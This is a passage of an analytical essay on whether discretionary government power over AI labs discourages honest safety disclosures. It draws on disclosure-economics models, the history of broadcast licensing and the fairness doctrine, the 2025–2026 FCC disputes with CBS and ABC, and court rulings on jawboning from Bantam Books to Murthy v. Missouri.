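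In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, each sender knows its own disclosure cost exactly, but its audience doesn't. They show that when disclosure costs are low, or the facts themselves are very uncertain, more uncertainty about the costs leads to less disclosure. They also fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between firms. A lab that can't predict what officials will do is also uncertain about its own cost, and how uncertain it is depends on how clear the rules are.

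### When nobody can check the claim

Many of a lab's most important statements can't be verified the way a test score can, such as a claim that a danger is "manageable" or that the lab is confident in its safeguards. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have used a different group of models for such statements since the early 1980s. They call the statements cheap talk, meaning that the sender can say anything without a direct penalty and the audience can't check it.

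*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a sender's interests differ from the audience's, the sender will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more informative communication can be.

Suppose a danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and officials want the strength of their response to match it. The lab wants a response 10 points milder. If officials believed its figures, the lab would report 10 points too low. Officials would learn to add 10, the lab would lower its figures further, and exact numbers would soon stop being credible. The lab can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 70. Officials respond to "below 70" with the average of that range, 35, and to "above 70" with 85. A lab whose model is exactly at 70 wants a response of 60, which is 25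 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one message. A lab at any other level does best by reporting the true range.

A lab that wanted a response only 2 points milder could credibly distinguish five ranges, but one that wanted a response 25 or more points milder could convey no information. A heavy and unpredictable sanction pushes the lab's interests away from the officials', so the theory predicts that labs that fear one will use vaguer language.

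The lab in this example never lies, since "below 70" is true of a model at 5 and of a model at 69. Officials who understand the lab's incentives aren't misled on average, but they respond too strongly to the model at 5 and too weakly to the model at 69. The public also reads the vague statement and may not know how much to discount it.

### When official power brings out more warnings

Officials can also reward warnings. An agency that wants a larger budget, or an administration that wants a reason to restrict a technology, might treat labs that raise alarms as responsible partners and labs that offer reassurance as suspect. That makes q negative, and labs then gain from publishing weak evidence or exaggerating it. If labs disclose 90% of the dangers in the earlier example of 1,000 models, but also issue false warnings about 20% of the harmless models, they produce 270 true warnings and 140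 false ones. About a third of all warnings are then wrong, which gives readers reason to discount the true ones too.

Rewarding labs for issuing warnings can do harm even if every warning is true. In Ding's model, nobody can fake a warning, and warnings help outsiders defend themselves. In one numerical example, a larger reward raises the share of projects with a public warning from 4.2% to 7.7%. Rivals also become more likely to respond to a warning by accelerating (100%, up from 61%). Accidents are slightly less likely with the smaller reward than if nobody could issue warnings, but slightly more likely with the larger one, because the extra racing outweighs the extra precautions. These results are calculated from assumed numbers and are not evidence that officials have rewarded warnings or that labs have responded to such rewards.

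Discretion also gives labs a reason to exaggerate the dangers of their rivals' models, since a lab can benefit from supplying thin evidence if officials will act on it. A lab gains from exaggerating when the added chance of a sanction on the rival, multiplied by the lab's benefit from that sanction, exceeds its expected loss from being caught. The other company's claim that preceded the June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that a private report can strongly influence officials, whether or not that one was accurate. Officials make false accusations riskier when they test such claims themselves and publish the reasons for their decisions.

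A lab may also accuse a rival of overstating the danger. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". If officials believed such a charge, a lab could lose credibility for giving an honest warning.

### When official power makes labs more honest

Power over labs improves honesty if officials use it to punish concealment. In the example with a $1 billion penalty, the disfavored lab published even though officials were no friendlier than before. This works only if the penalty for hiding a danger is larger than any penalty for reporting it. Officials also need a way to detect concealment, such as their own tests or reports from employees, and every lab has to expect the same treatment. If officials overlook concealment by their friends, H is close to zero for those labs, and friendly relations become a reason to hide dangers.

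Early government testing could make labs more willing to publish alarming results, even though they may see the testing as a threat. If officials have already seen a result, they learn nothing new from its publication, so publishing it adds little to the chance of a sanction unless an official objects to the publicity more than to the danger.

A theoretical model of ordinary companies supports part of this argument. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) show that firms disclose more when they face the prospect of stricter disclosure rules, but mostly just enough to prevent those rules. Preventing them often requires some firms to disclose more than others, which tempts each firm to leave the extra disclosure to its competitors. A lab under this kind of pressure might publish a longer system card and still leave out its worst finding.

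Legal liability has mixed effects too. According to *No news is good news* (2016), the risk of lawsuits leads managers to release bad news early, but it also crowds out good news, because investors start to read silence as a good sign. If labs reliably announced dangers, silence about an AI model would be a good sign too. The article mentions Toyota's criminal settlement over concealed safety problems, which Eric Holder, then US attorney general, called the largest such penalty ever imposed on a car company. An H that large would outweigh many fears of a sanction, unless s were tiny.

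However, a bigger penalty doesn't always lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that a seller may disclose less often when damages rise or when concealment is easier to detect. In Dye's model the damages go to the buyers, and buyers who expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something will pay more for an asset they know little about. This makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government wouldn't have this effect, because it wouldn't make customers less suspicious of a silent lab.

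### Vague rules and clear ones

Suppose a lab has 100 findings it could publish, and officials would impose a sanction over five of them. As in the original example, publishing a finding brings a benefit of $50 million, a sanction causes a loss of $2 billion, and a withheld finding has no chance of being discovered. Under a clear rule, the lab can identify the five findings that would be sanctioned, so it withholds only those and publishes the other 95. Under a vague rule, it can't tell which five they are, so each finding carries a 5% chance of a sanction. That is an expected cost of $100 million, which exceeds the $50 million benefit, so the lab withholds all 100. Officials are equally strict in both cases, but the vague rule deprives the public of 95 warnings that no official would have punished.

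A vague rule can lead a lab to publish more of its worst findings than a clear rule would, if the lab thinks the chance of punishment is small (below 2.5% per finding in this example). Suppose officials would punish only two findings in 100. The expected cost under a vague rule is then $40 million per finding, and the lab publishes everything, including the two worst findings, which it would have hidden under a clear rule. A lab on good terms with officials is more likely to see the threat as small, so under a vague rule a favored lab may publish everything while a disfavored one publishes nothing. Under a clear rule that officials actually follow, both publish the same 95 or 98 findings.

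A clear rule still gives labs no reason to publish findings above the line, where a sanction is certain. It also gives them a reason to look for test conditions that keep a result just below the line. Publishing a finding above the line would be worthwhile only if the expected cost of concealing it exceeded $1.95 billion. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $19.5 billion, which few companies could pay, while at 90% a penalty of about $2.2 billion would be enough. For the most serious dangers, officials' ability to discover concealment therefore matters more than how harshly they can punish it.

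All these examples assume that a lab cares only about average outcomes. A lab that depends on one big release may care a great deal about avoiding the worst case, which makes vague rules especially hard on it. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes research by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng on senders who dislike risk and don't know what their audience wants. Senders with extreme information stay silent because it could be received very well or very badly, while those with moderate information disclose it. An AI lab could face the same uncertainty over a model with exceptional hacking ability, since disclosing that ability might win the lab a defense contract or get the model banned.

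Bond and Zeng cite studies in which top business schools were the least likely to publish their rankings and the best-rated restaurants didn't display their hygiene grades. The pattern fits their theory, but a famous school may not need to advertise. Their mechanism also requires the sender to be both uncertain and risk-averse. If the sender is uncertain but doesn't mind risk, unraveling still happens.

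The federal review framework is unpublished, so its threshold is unclear to the public and apparently to the labs too. If labs see the threat as serious, the model predicts that publishing the threshold would lead them to disclose more mild and moderate warnings, with most of the additional warnings coming from labs that officials dislike. It also predicts that labs would be no more candid about results above the threshold unless officials could find those results on their own.

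## Broadcast licensing: how speech changed when licenses depended on officials

Since 1927, federal officials have decided whether each radio station, and later each television station, serves the public well enough to keep its license. Broadcasting therefore offers almost a century of evidence on whether companies say less when officials control their right to operate. By May 2026, critics of the White House's AI plans were comparing them to broadcast regulation. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a columnist engaged to an Anthropic employee relayed the critics' fear that officials would block models with "woke" output or demand favors. The columnist asked readers to picture the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under its chair, Brendan Carr, "but for AI".

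### Why officials rarely need to take a license away

The FCC has up to five commissioners, and the president chooses the chair. A broadcast license lasts up to eight years, after which the FCC must renew it if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations and no pattern of abuse. The standard for mergers is similarly broad, because the FCC must find that the sale of a station serves the public interest. Each national network owns stations in the largest cities, so officials can put pressure on a network through its stations' licenses, even though the network itself isn't licensed.

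Congress banned censorship in the same 1927 law that set the public interest standard. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, ask how officials could prefer one station's speech to another's without censoring somebody. Stations have occasionally lost a license over what they broadcast. In the early 1930s regulators refused to renew the license of Bob Shuler, a Los Angeles minister with about 600,000 regular listeners, whose on-air attacks had driven several city officials from office. A federal court held that this wasn't censorship, because the regulators had judged past broadcasts, not blocked future ones.

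The threat of losing a license is usually enough to change what a broadcaster says. In 1941 the FCC renewed the Boston license of a New England network that had opposed Roosevelt's New Deal, but only after the network promised to stop broadcasting editorials.

Delay and legal fees also put pressure on stations. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) explain in *Chilling the Internet?* that until 1981 radio and television licenses lasted three years, and any outsider could apply for one that was expiring. The FCC usually sided with the existing owner, but the contest delayed the renewal and made it much more expensive. Congress abolished these contests in 1996. Mergers now give officials more leverage than renewals do. A station can keep broadcasting while its renewal is pending, but a merger can't close until the FCC approves it, and every month of waiting costs both companies money. In the lab's calculation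 set out earlier, the loss L can be the cost of a long review, even if the license is never in real danger.

### The fairness doctrine and the radio right

The fairness doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and to give people with opposing views a reasonable chance to reply. A station could meet the first requirement with very little programming, but every controversial program exposed it to complaints under the second. From 1963, stations also had to give free airtime to opponents who said they couldn't pay.

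The Kennedy administration and the Democratic Party used the doctrine against conservative radio hosts. While the Senate was considering a nuclear test ban treaty, a committee set up and funded by Democrats demanded free reply time whenever a conservative broadcaster attacked the treaty. The party then wrote a kit on how to demand airtime and used the same method in the 1964 election. Bill Ruder, a Commerce Department official under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided the programs cost too much. According to Hazlett and Sosa, the effort produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. Samples and Matzko report about 1,700 free broadcasts, which would total far fewer hours if most ran for about 15 minutes.

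Small stations were the easiest to pressure. Martin Firestone, a former FCC staff member, wrote in a confidential report to the party that many carried the programs for cash and would start dropping them if replies became "bothersome and burdensome". Samples and Matzko conclude that hundreds of stations dropped conservative programs, though they describe targeted tax audits of broadcasters as part of the same campaign.

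One complaint reached the Supreme Court. In November 1964 the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. Cook demanded free time to reply, and the station offered to sell it at the price Hargis paid, $7.50 for 15 minutes. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court ruled 8–0 for the FCC. The justices agreed that self-censorship by broadcasters would be "a serious matter", but they saw no proof of it and left room to reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage. They didn't know that the Democratic National Committee had been listening to Hargis's program, alerted Cook and helped with the complaints. Most of the stations that carried the program dropped it. More than a decade later, Hargis said that many stations were still afraid to run it.

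Both histories come from opponents of content rules, and Hazlett and Sosa rely heavily on a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News. The histories' best evidence is the organizers' own words, which establish the campaign's purpose but not how many stations would have dropped the programs anyway.

A later fight over a California recycling measure better isolates the effect on stations. Supporters of the measure wired 500 stations and demanded free airtime from any that ran the beverage industry's ads against it. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the ads. No official had threatened anyone, but the rule let private campaigners make their opponents' ads expensive for stations to run.

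### Nixon, CBS and the Washington Post

Republicans copied the method. Samples and Matzko recount that the Nixon aide Jeb Magruder admired how freely the Kennedy administration had used its powers, and proposed official complaints to the FCC as part of a more targeted campaign against hostile coverage. Another aide, Charles Colson, visited the heads of the three television networks in September 1970 and then phoned CBS's top executives about once a month. He reported that the network heads were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic", though he had reason to exaggerate.

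In mid-1973, after its chairman William Paley had met Nixon's chief of staff, CBS announced that it would no longer broadcast analysis immediately after presidential speeches. It also dropped a radio commentary in which its correspondent Roger Mudd criticized the decision. Paley denied yielding to pressure and said the aim was fairer coverage. About four and a half months later, someone leaked a memo describing the White House meeting, and CBS brought the analysis back. The leak and the reversal make Paley's explanation hard to believe, though they don't disprove it.

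The Washington Post company was open to pressure through its television stations, which needed licenses, although its newspaper did not. On August 9, 1972, Nixon dictated a memo to his aide John Ehrlichman. The memo's subjects, according to the log in the Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes*, include the Post's publisher Katharine Graham, television licenses and "post-election plans". In a separate 1972 conversation, which Hazlett and Sosa quote, Nixon said the Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its Watergate coverage because it had a television station whose license was coming up for renewal.

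Broadcasting's *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (1973) reported in January that Post-Newsweek's stations in Jacksonville and Miami, Florida, were the first to have their licenses challenged that year, and that Nixon supporters were prominent among the challengers. An earlier challenger in Jacksonville later became finance chairman of Nixon's 1972 campaign in the state. But the challengers may also have had commercial motives. A television license was valuable, and the FCC had recently shown that an owner could lose one. The Nixon-era *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal* records that in January 1969 the commission took Boston's Channel 5 from a newspaper company and gave it to a rival applicant. By January 1973, 143 stations around the country were awaiting renewal.

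The Post kept its licenses and continued reporting on Watergate, but the challenges hurt its share price. Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage* reports that the price fell by more than half, from $38 to $16 or $17, in the months after the challenges. The whole stock market was falling in 1973, so the challenges can't account for all of the drop.

Political influence on the FCC extended beyond the Kennedy and Nixon administrations. Ray (1990), in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation*, drew on 17 years as head of the commission's complaints division and found that some licensing decisions shifted with the political climate under both parties.

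### What radio stations did when the doctrine ended

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged controversial programs. It relied mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who stood to gain from repeal. The commission ended the doctrine in August 1987. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 on policy grounds, without ruling on whether the doctrine was constitutional (Magarian 2012).

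The repeal let Hazlett and Sosa look for a chilling effect in what stations did rather than in what their owners said. They used the formats that stations nationwide listed in an industry yearbook from 1975 to 1995. A format counted if a station broadcast it for more than 20 hours a week, so one station could have several. They then grouped the formats into broad categories, including an informational one that was mainly news and talk.

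| Share of formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AM, informational | 4.29% | 27.60% |
| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| FM, informational | 4.64% | 7.39% |
| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

Almost all of the growth on AM came after repeal. The informational share rose only about 2.4 percentage points between 1975 and 1987, then 20.9 points in the next eight years. The researchers also found a statistically significant break after 1987, but little effect from a 1981 reform in which the FCC dropped its guideline that AM stations give 8% of their time to non-entertainment programs. Stations kept airing news and talk after that guideline ended, and they added much more once controversial programs no longer brought demands for free airtime.

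The headline figure of 27.6% is somewhat inflated. Hazlett and Sosa's published format counts add up to that share only if the informational category includes 325 sports listings, and few people would have filed fairness complaints about sports programs. Without sports, the 1995 share is about 23%, which is still more than five times the 1975 level.

Other changes in radio could also explain much of the rise. FM offered stereo and better sound, and it overtook AM in total listening in 1979. AM stations that were losing their music audience needed other programming, and talk doesn't need high fidelity. POV's *The Rise of Talk Radio* lists the loss of music to FM first among the causes of the talk boom and the end of the doctrine second. Ditingo (1995), in *The Remaking of Radio*, adds satellite networks, which made it easy for stations across the country to carry the same host. In explaining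 later growth, Jeffrey Berry and Sarah Sobieraj argue that many stations switched to talk because music had become unprofitable (summarized in The Wilson Quarterly, 2012).

The FM figures support these rival explanations. The doctrine ended for both bands on the same day, yet the informational share on FM rose by less than three points in 20 years. If fear of complaints had been the main thing holding stations back, more FM stations should have switched. The timing supports Hazlett and Sosa, since AM had been losing listeners to FM for years before 1987 without turning to talk on this scale. Probably the loss of music gave AM stations a motive to switch to talk, and repeal removed a risk that had kept many of them from switching. The study has no comparison group of stations that stayed under the doctrine, so how much each cause contributed is unknown. It also counts the formats that stations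 listed, and does not measure how accurate their programs were or how critical of the government.

### Paramount, Kimmel and ABC, 2025–2026

Trump sued CBS in October 2024, accusing it of editing a *60 Minutes* interview to make Kamala Harris look better. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed FCC approval for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, said in November 2024 that a complaint about the same interview would probably come up in the merger review. In July 2025 Paramount settled the suit for $16 million, most of it for Trump's future presidential library, and did not apologize. About three weeks later the FCC approved the merger, after Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints about CBS's coverage and to run no diversity programs.

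Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger, and companies often settle weak lawsuits to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. But few such companies need a decision from an agency whose chair the plaintiff appointed. CBS had already broadcast the interview, so any effect of the settlement would be on later coverage. Between the settlement and the approval, CBS announced that it would end Stephen Colbert's late-night show in May 2026. Colbert had called the settlement a "big fat bribe" three days earlier. CBS said the decision was purely financial, and the show was reportedly losing about $40 million a year. The timing is suspicious, but the losses alone would be a sufficient reason to end the show.

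The threat was plainer in the case of Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night show on Disney-owned ABC. On September 17, 2025, Carr criticized Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and said of the broadcasters, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates, said it would stop carrying the show, ABC suspended it, and Sinclair, another large station owner, followed. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, but said it made the decision without contacting the agency. Disney said it wanted to avoid inflaming a tense moment, and both Disney and Nexstar also faced anger from viewers. Carr denied that the government was responsible and blamed Kimmel's ratings.

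Kimmel returned to ABC six days later, after a public outcry and calls to cancel Disney subscriptions, and criticized Trump and Carr on his first night back. Nexstar and Sinclair resumed the show three days after that. The sequence of events is strong evidence that Carr's remarks influenced the suspension, though affiliates and viewers were also pressing for it.

In January 2026 the FCC warned that talk shows might not be exempt from the rule that gives rival candidates equal airtime. The next month Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS's lawyers had kept an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, off the air. CBS said it had only advised that the broadcast could entitle Talarico's rivals to equal time. Colbert's show put the interview on YouTube, which needs no broadcast license.

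In the largest FCC case of 2026, the commission ordered eight ABC-owned stations in the spring to apply for license renewal two to five years early (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*). The FCC said it was acting on Disney's diversity policies, but the order also followed months of criticism of Trump on Kimmel's show. When Disney sued in August, Carr replied that it was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court" and that the commission had made no decision on the renewals (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). ABC's lawyer answered that the waiting was itself the harm, comparing it to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*).

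On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the review and refused to dismiss the suit. She found that ABC and Disney were likely to prove retaliation (Lindsay 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She wrote that it was "not a close case" and that Carr "has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders" (Butts 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC says it will appeal.

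*ABC Stations Tout Community Support for License Renewals* (Winslow, 2026) describes a July filing in which ABC's stations accused the administration of trying to create a media industry "too fearful of official reprisal to report the news freely". Disney had already paid $15 million in December 2024 to settle a defamation suit by Trump and had then suspended Kimmel, but neither concession prevented the early review. The stations' criticism fits the earlier prediction that a company has little reason to hold back once it expects a penalty whatever it says.

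### Why the Supreme Court distrusts unlimited discretion

The clearest legal account of self-censorship under licensing comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a 4–3 decision about newspaper vending boxes. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse yearly permits to put the boxes on public property. The mayor had to give a reason for a refusal, but the ordinance didn't limit the acceptable reasons. The mayor could also attach any terms "deemed necessary and reasonable". The Plain Dealer sued without applying for a permit, so the justices first had to decide whether a newspaper could challenge the mayor's power before the mayor had used it against the paper.

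In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co. (1988), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could challenge the mayor's discretion over permits for newspaper boxes without first being refused one, because that power could do harm before anyone abused it. Justice Brennan's opinion imagines a newspaper that depends on sales from the boxes. Shortly before an election, it might endorse the mayor or hold back criticism in the hope of a quick and favorable decision. A court that reviewed only individual refusals would miss this self-censorship, because there would be no refusal to review.

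The second danger is that abuse would be hard to prove. If an ordinance contains no standards, an official who refuses a permit out of spite can find an acceptable reason afterwards, and a judge has no standard to check that reason against. A small newspaper may be unable to afford the lawsuit, and a victory could come too late. The justices therefore required neutral criteria in the law itself, in a binding interpretation of it or in well-established practice. They refused to presume that the mayor would act in good faith, and they held that neither a duty to state reasons nor quick court review could replace those criteria.

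Justice White argued in dissent that if a city could ban newspaper boxes altogether, it could also license them. Brennan answered that licensing, unlike a ban, lets an official favor some newspapers over others.

The decision covers only licensing laws with a close enough connection to expression. The Lakewood ordinance qualified because it was aimed at the circulation of newspapers and because the newspaper had to reapply every year, which let the mayor judge it by what it had already printed. Brennan contrasted this with building permits, which officials could occasionally use against an unpopular newspaper but which mostly have nothing to do with speech. A soda vendor wouldn't have the same claim as a newspaper, since refusing to let it install a machine doesn't prevent it from speaking.

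### How far the comparison reaches AI labs

A broadcast license covers the speech itself, whereas a lab's warning is information about a product that officials may hold back. Officials have no good reason to refuse to renew a station's license because it criticized the president, but they may have an excellent reason to delay a model because its maker reports that it can break into banks. Even a fair system would therefore give labs some reason to soften their warnings, so softer warnings alone wouldn't show that officials had abused their power. If officials did delay a model to punish a lab for a frank system card, the lab would have trouble proving it, because the card would also contain a legitimate reason for the delay.

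*Lakewood* doesn't give labs an easy legal argument either. The government can say that export controls and procurement rules are general laws like building codes, and that a lab remains free to publish whatever it likes while officials decide about its model. A lab falls somewhere between the newspaper and the soda vendor, because officials don't license its reports but do read them before deciding about the product. The Court was also willing to trust building permits partly because judges can compare a suspicious decision with the many ordinary ones. There are hardly any ordinary decisions about frontier models to compare, and the government has kept most of its reasons private.

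The comparison with broadcasting is much closer when a lab criticizes policy. Officials learn nothing from an executive's essay on military surveillance about whether the company's next model is safe to release, just as they learned nothing from the Post's Watergate stories about how well its Florida stations served their viewers. In both cases, officials can use their power over one part of a business to punish speech by another. Labs also return to the same officials with every new model, much more often than stations renew their licenses, and those officials can remember what a lab said last time.

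Broadcasting also shows that pressure can work without a final penalty. The Post kept its stations, CBS never lost a license during its dispute with Nixon, and Carr had taken no formal action when ABC suspended Kimmel. A court that looks only for revoked licenses would miss all three cases, just as one that looks only for permanently banned models would miss similar pressure on AI labs. In jawboning cases, courts use the coercion test to separate this kind of pressure from ordinary persuasion.

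The record gives less support to the idea that labs will weaken their technical findings. Most of these cases concern opinion and political coverage, which a station sells to its audience. When Kimmel went off the air, millions of people noticed at once, and Disney risked losing subscribers. CBS restored its analysis only after the leak. Hargis had fewer powerful defenders, and many stations never brought his program back. A safety warning earns a lab little revenue, and if the lab cuts a paragraph from a system card before publishing it, readers don't know anything is missing.

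## Jawboning cases: when a request becomes a threat

American officials may criticize a company as harshly as they like and ask it to change course, but they may not use state power to make it punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts have spent six decades working out how to tell a request from a threat when nobody has issued an order. The case records also include emails and testimony about how companies behave when an official pressures them. The public has very little such evidence about AI labs and the White House.

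### Paperbacks, credit cards and gun insurance

In the late 1950s, a Rhode Island commission on youth morality began sending notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that supplied several publishers' paperbacks to most of the state. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. In the notices, it listed titles it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18, thanked the wholesaler in advance for cooperating, and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually came by afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped filling orders for the listed books and sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops. Silverstein testified that the aim was to avoid a court case.

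Silverstein never sued, but four publishers did, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1 in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The Court held that the wholesaler hadn't complied voluntarily and that the commission had set up an informal system of prior restraint. It let the publishers sue over notices sent to the wholesaler, partly because a wholesaler that loses a few titles has little reason to sue.

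Sheriff Tom Dart of Cook County, Illinois, had even less formal power over the companies he wrote to. In June 2015 Dart asked Visa and Mastercard to "immediately cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy ads on Backpage, a classified-ads site whose adult section he blamed for sex trafficking. He signed as sheriff, cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. His office also told Visa that the tone of a planned press conference would change if Visa dropped the site. Both companies cut Backpage off within days.

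Backpage sued, and a Visa executive swore that the company had not felt threatened. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago gave that statement little weight because an executive would hardly admit to being afraid of a sheriff. The court ordered Sheriff Dart to stop threatening the company. He could campaign against the site as a citizen, but his letter to Visa used his office to hint at prosecution.

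Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which could investigate any insurer in the state, refer cases to prosecutors and negotiate fines. In 2017 the department began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance program endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA) that illegally covered intentional shootings. Thirteen days after the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA's complaint, she told them she was "less interested in pursuing" violations unrelated to the NRA "so long as Lloyd's ceased providing insurance to gun groups". In April she wrote to banks and insurers, encouraging them to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's ended its NRA business in May. Lloyd's and two other companies admitted breaking insurance law, paid a total of $13.3 million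 in fines, and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed programs, even lawful ones.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NRA, holding that an official violates the First Amendment if her conduct, seen in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat" of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Vullo argued that the policies were illegal, which the NRA conceded, and that she had targeted business relationships rather than speech. Neither argument protected her if she was trying to punish the NRA's advocacy. According to the complaint, Vullo was prepared to overlook similar policies offered by other groups, including the New York State Bar Association.

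The justices had to assume that the complaint was true because the case had not yet reached the evidence stage. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stressed that the NRA would still have to prove its allegations at trial, but no trial followed. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The court found no such ruling about officials who regulate the "nonexpressive conduct of third parties". The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

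### What courts weigh

Several federal appeals courts distinguish persuasion from coercion using the same four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, their authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court approved these factors in the NRA case as a useful but incomplete guide (full opinion reproduced by FindLaw, 2024).

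Authority matters because people find it harder to ignore someone who can hurt them. The opinion compares a stern letter from a federal prosecutor in Manhattan with one from an out-of-state school board. But the courts in *Bantam Books* and *Backpage* both ruled against officials who had no direct power to penalize the recipient.

A politely worded request can still be coercive. The appeals court originally found Vullo's letters "even-handed" and "nonthreatening", and the Supreme Court faulted it for reading them apart from the Lloyd's meeting. An offer of leniency can also be coercive. The justices adopted the federal government's argument that the Constitution treats "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way" alike.

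These factors leave judges a lot of discretion. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the ruling, warned that they might sometimes mislead, and Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* argued that officials still didn't know where the limit was. Regulators could accept the decision because its facts were so extreme. Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, said in Bloomberg Government's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court’s Narrow NRA Ruling* that wherever the line was, "this went way over it".

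Justice Jackson added that proof of coercion isn't enough, because governments coerce people lawfully every time they enforce a statute. A court must also ask how the coercion harmed somebody's speech. Forcing a wholesaler to pull books plainly suppresses speech, but forcing an insurer to cancel a policy does not plainly do so, and Jackson thought the law of retaliation suited the NRA's complaint better. The Second Circuit later distinguished coercion from retaliation by timing. An official coerces people by threatening them before they speak or act, and retaliates by punishing them afterwards.

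### Tracing a company's choice to an official

Four weeks after the NRA decision, the Supreme Court made informal pressure much harder to challenge. Biden administration officials had spent months urging Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, sometimes angrily, to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five social media users sued, and in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the justices ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing. A plaintiff has standing only if the defendant caused an injury that a court can remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that a platform would probably soon restrict at least one of them because of an official's actions.

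The plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri couldn't show that government pressure had caused the platforms to restrict their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons to do so. Facebook and other platforms had started restricting COVID-19 posts before many of the contacts with officials, had consulted outside experts, and had refused some of the government's requests. Much of the pressure had eased by the time of the lawsuit. The majority ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Alito, writing for three dissenters, thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown a sufficient link between White House pressure and Facebook's restrictions on her. He warned that the ruling would teach officials that a sophisticated enough coercive campaign could succeed.

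Official pressure can have a large effect that no individual can prove. Suppose a platform would have removed 70 of 100 disputed posts under its own rules, and removes 90 after officials complain. The officials caused 20 removals. But unless something distinguishes those 20 posts, each of the 90 authors can show only a 22% chance that the officials were responsible for the removal, so all of them would lose. The same problem would arise if fear of officials led an AI lab to cut a few more paragraphs from a system card that it was already shortening for ordinary reasons.

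Two months after the *Murthy* ruling, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company over COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire. Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong and regretted not having been "more outspoken" about it. The letter is good evidence that a very large company can come under official pressure and keep fairly quiet about it. It is weaker evidence that the pressure changed what Meta did, because Zuckerberg also wrote that the decisions were Meta's own.

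The letter's timing is also a problem, because a company's account of how one administration pressured it may be partly an attempt to please the next. Zuckerberg was writing ten weeks before an election, to a committee that had subpoenaed Meta, and Donald Trump had publicly warned him that summer about prison for election fraud. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked him whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats.

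A July 2021 email obtained by Jordan's committee is better evidence because the writer wasn't addressing politicians. A Facebook executive had asked why the company removed claims that the virus was man-made. A colleague replied that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and shouldn't have removed them. The phrase "and others" still leaves the government's share of the responsibility unclear.

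### Rosado v. Bondi

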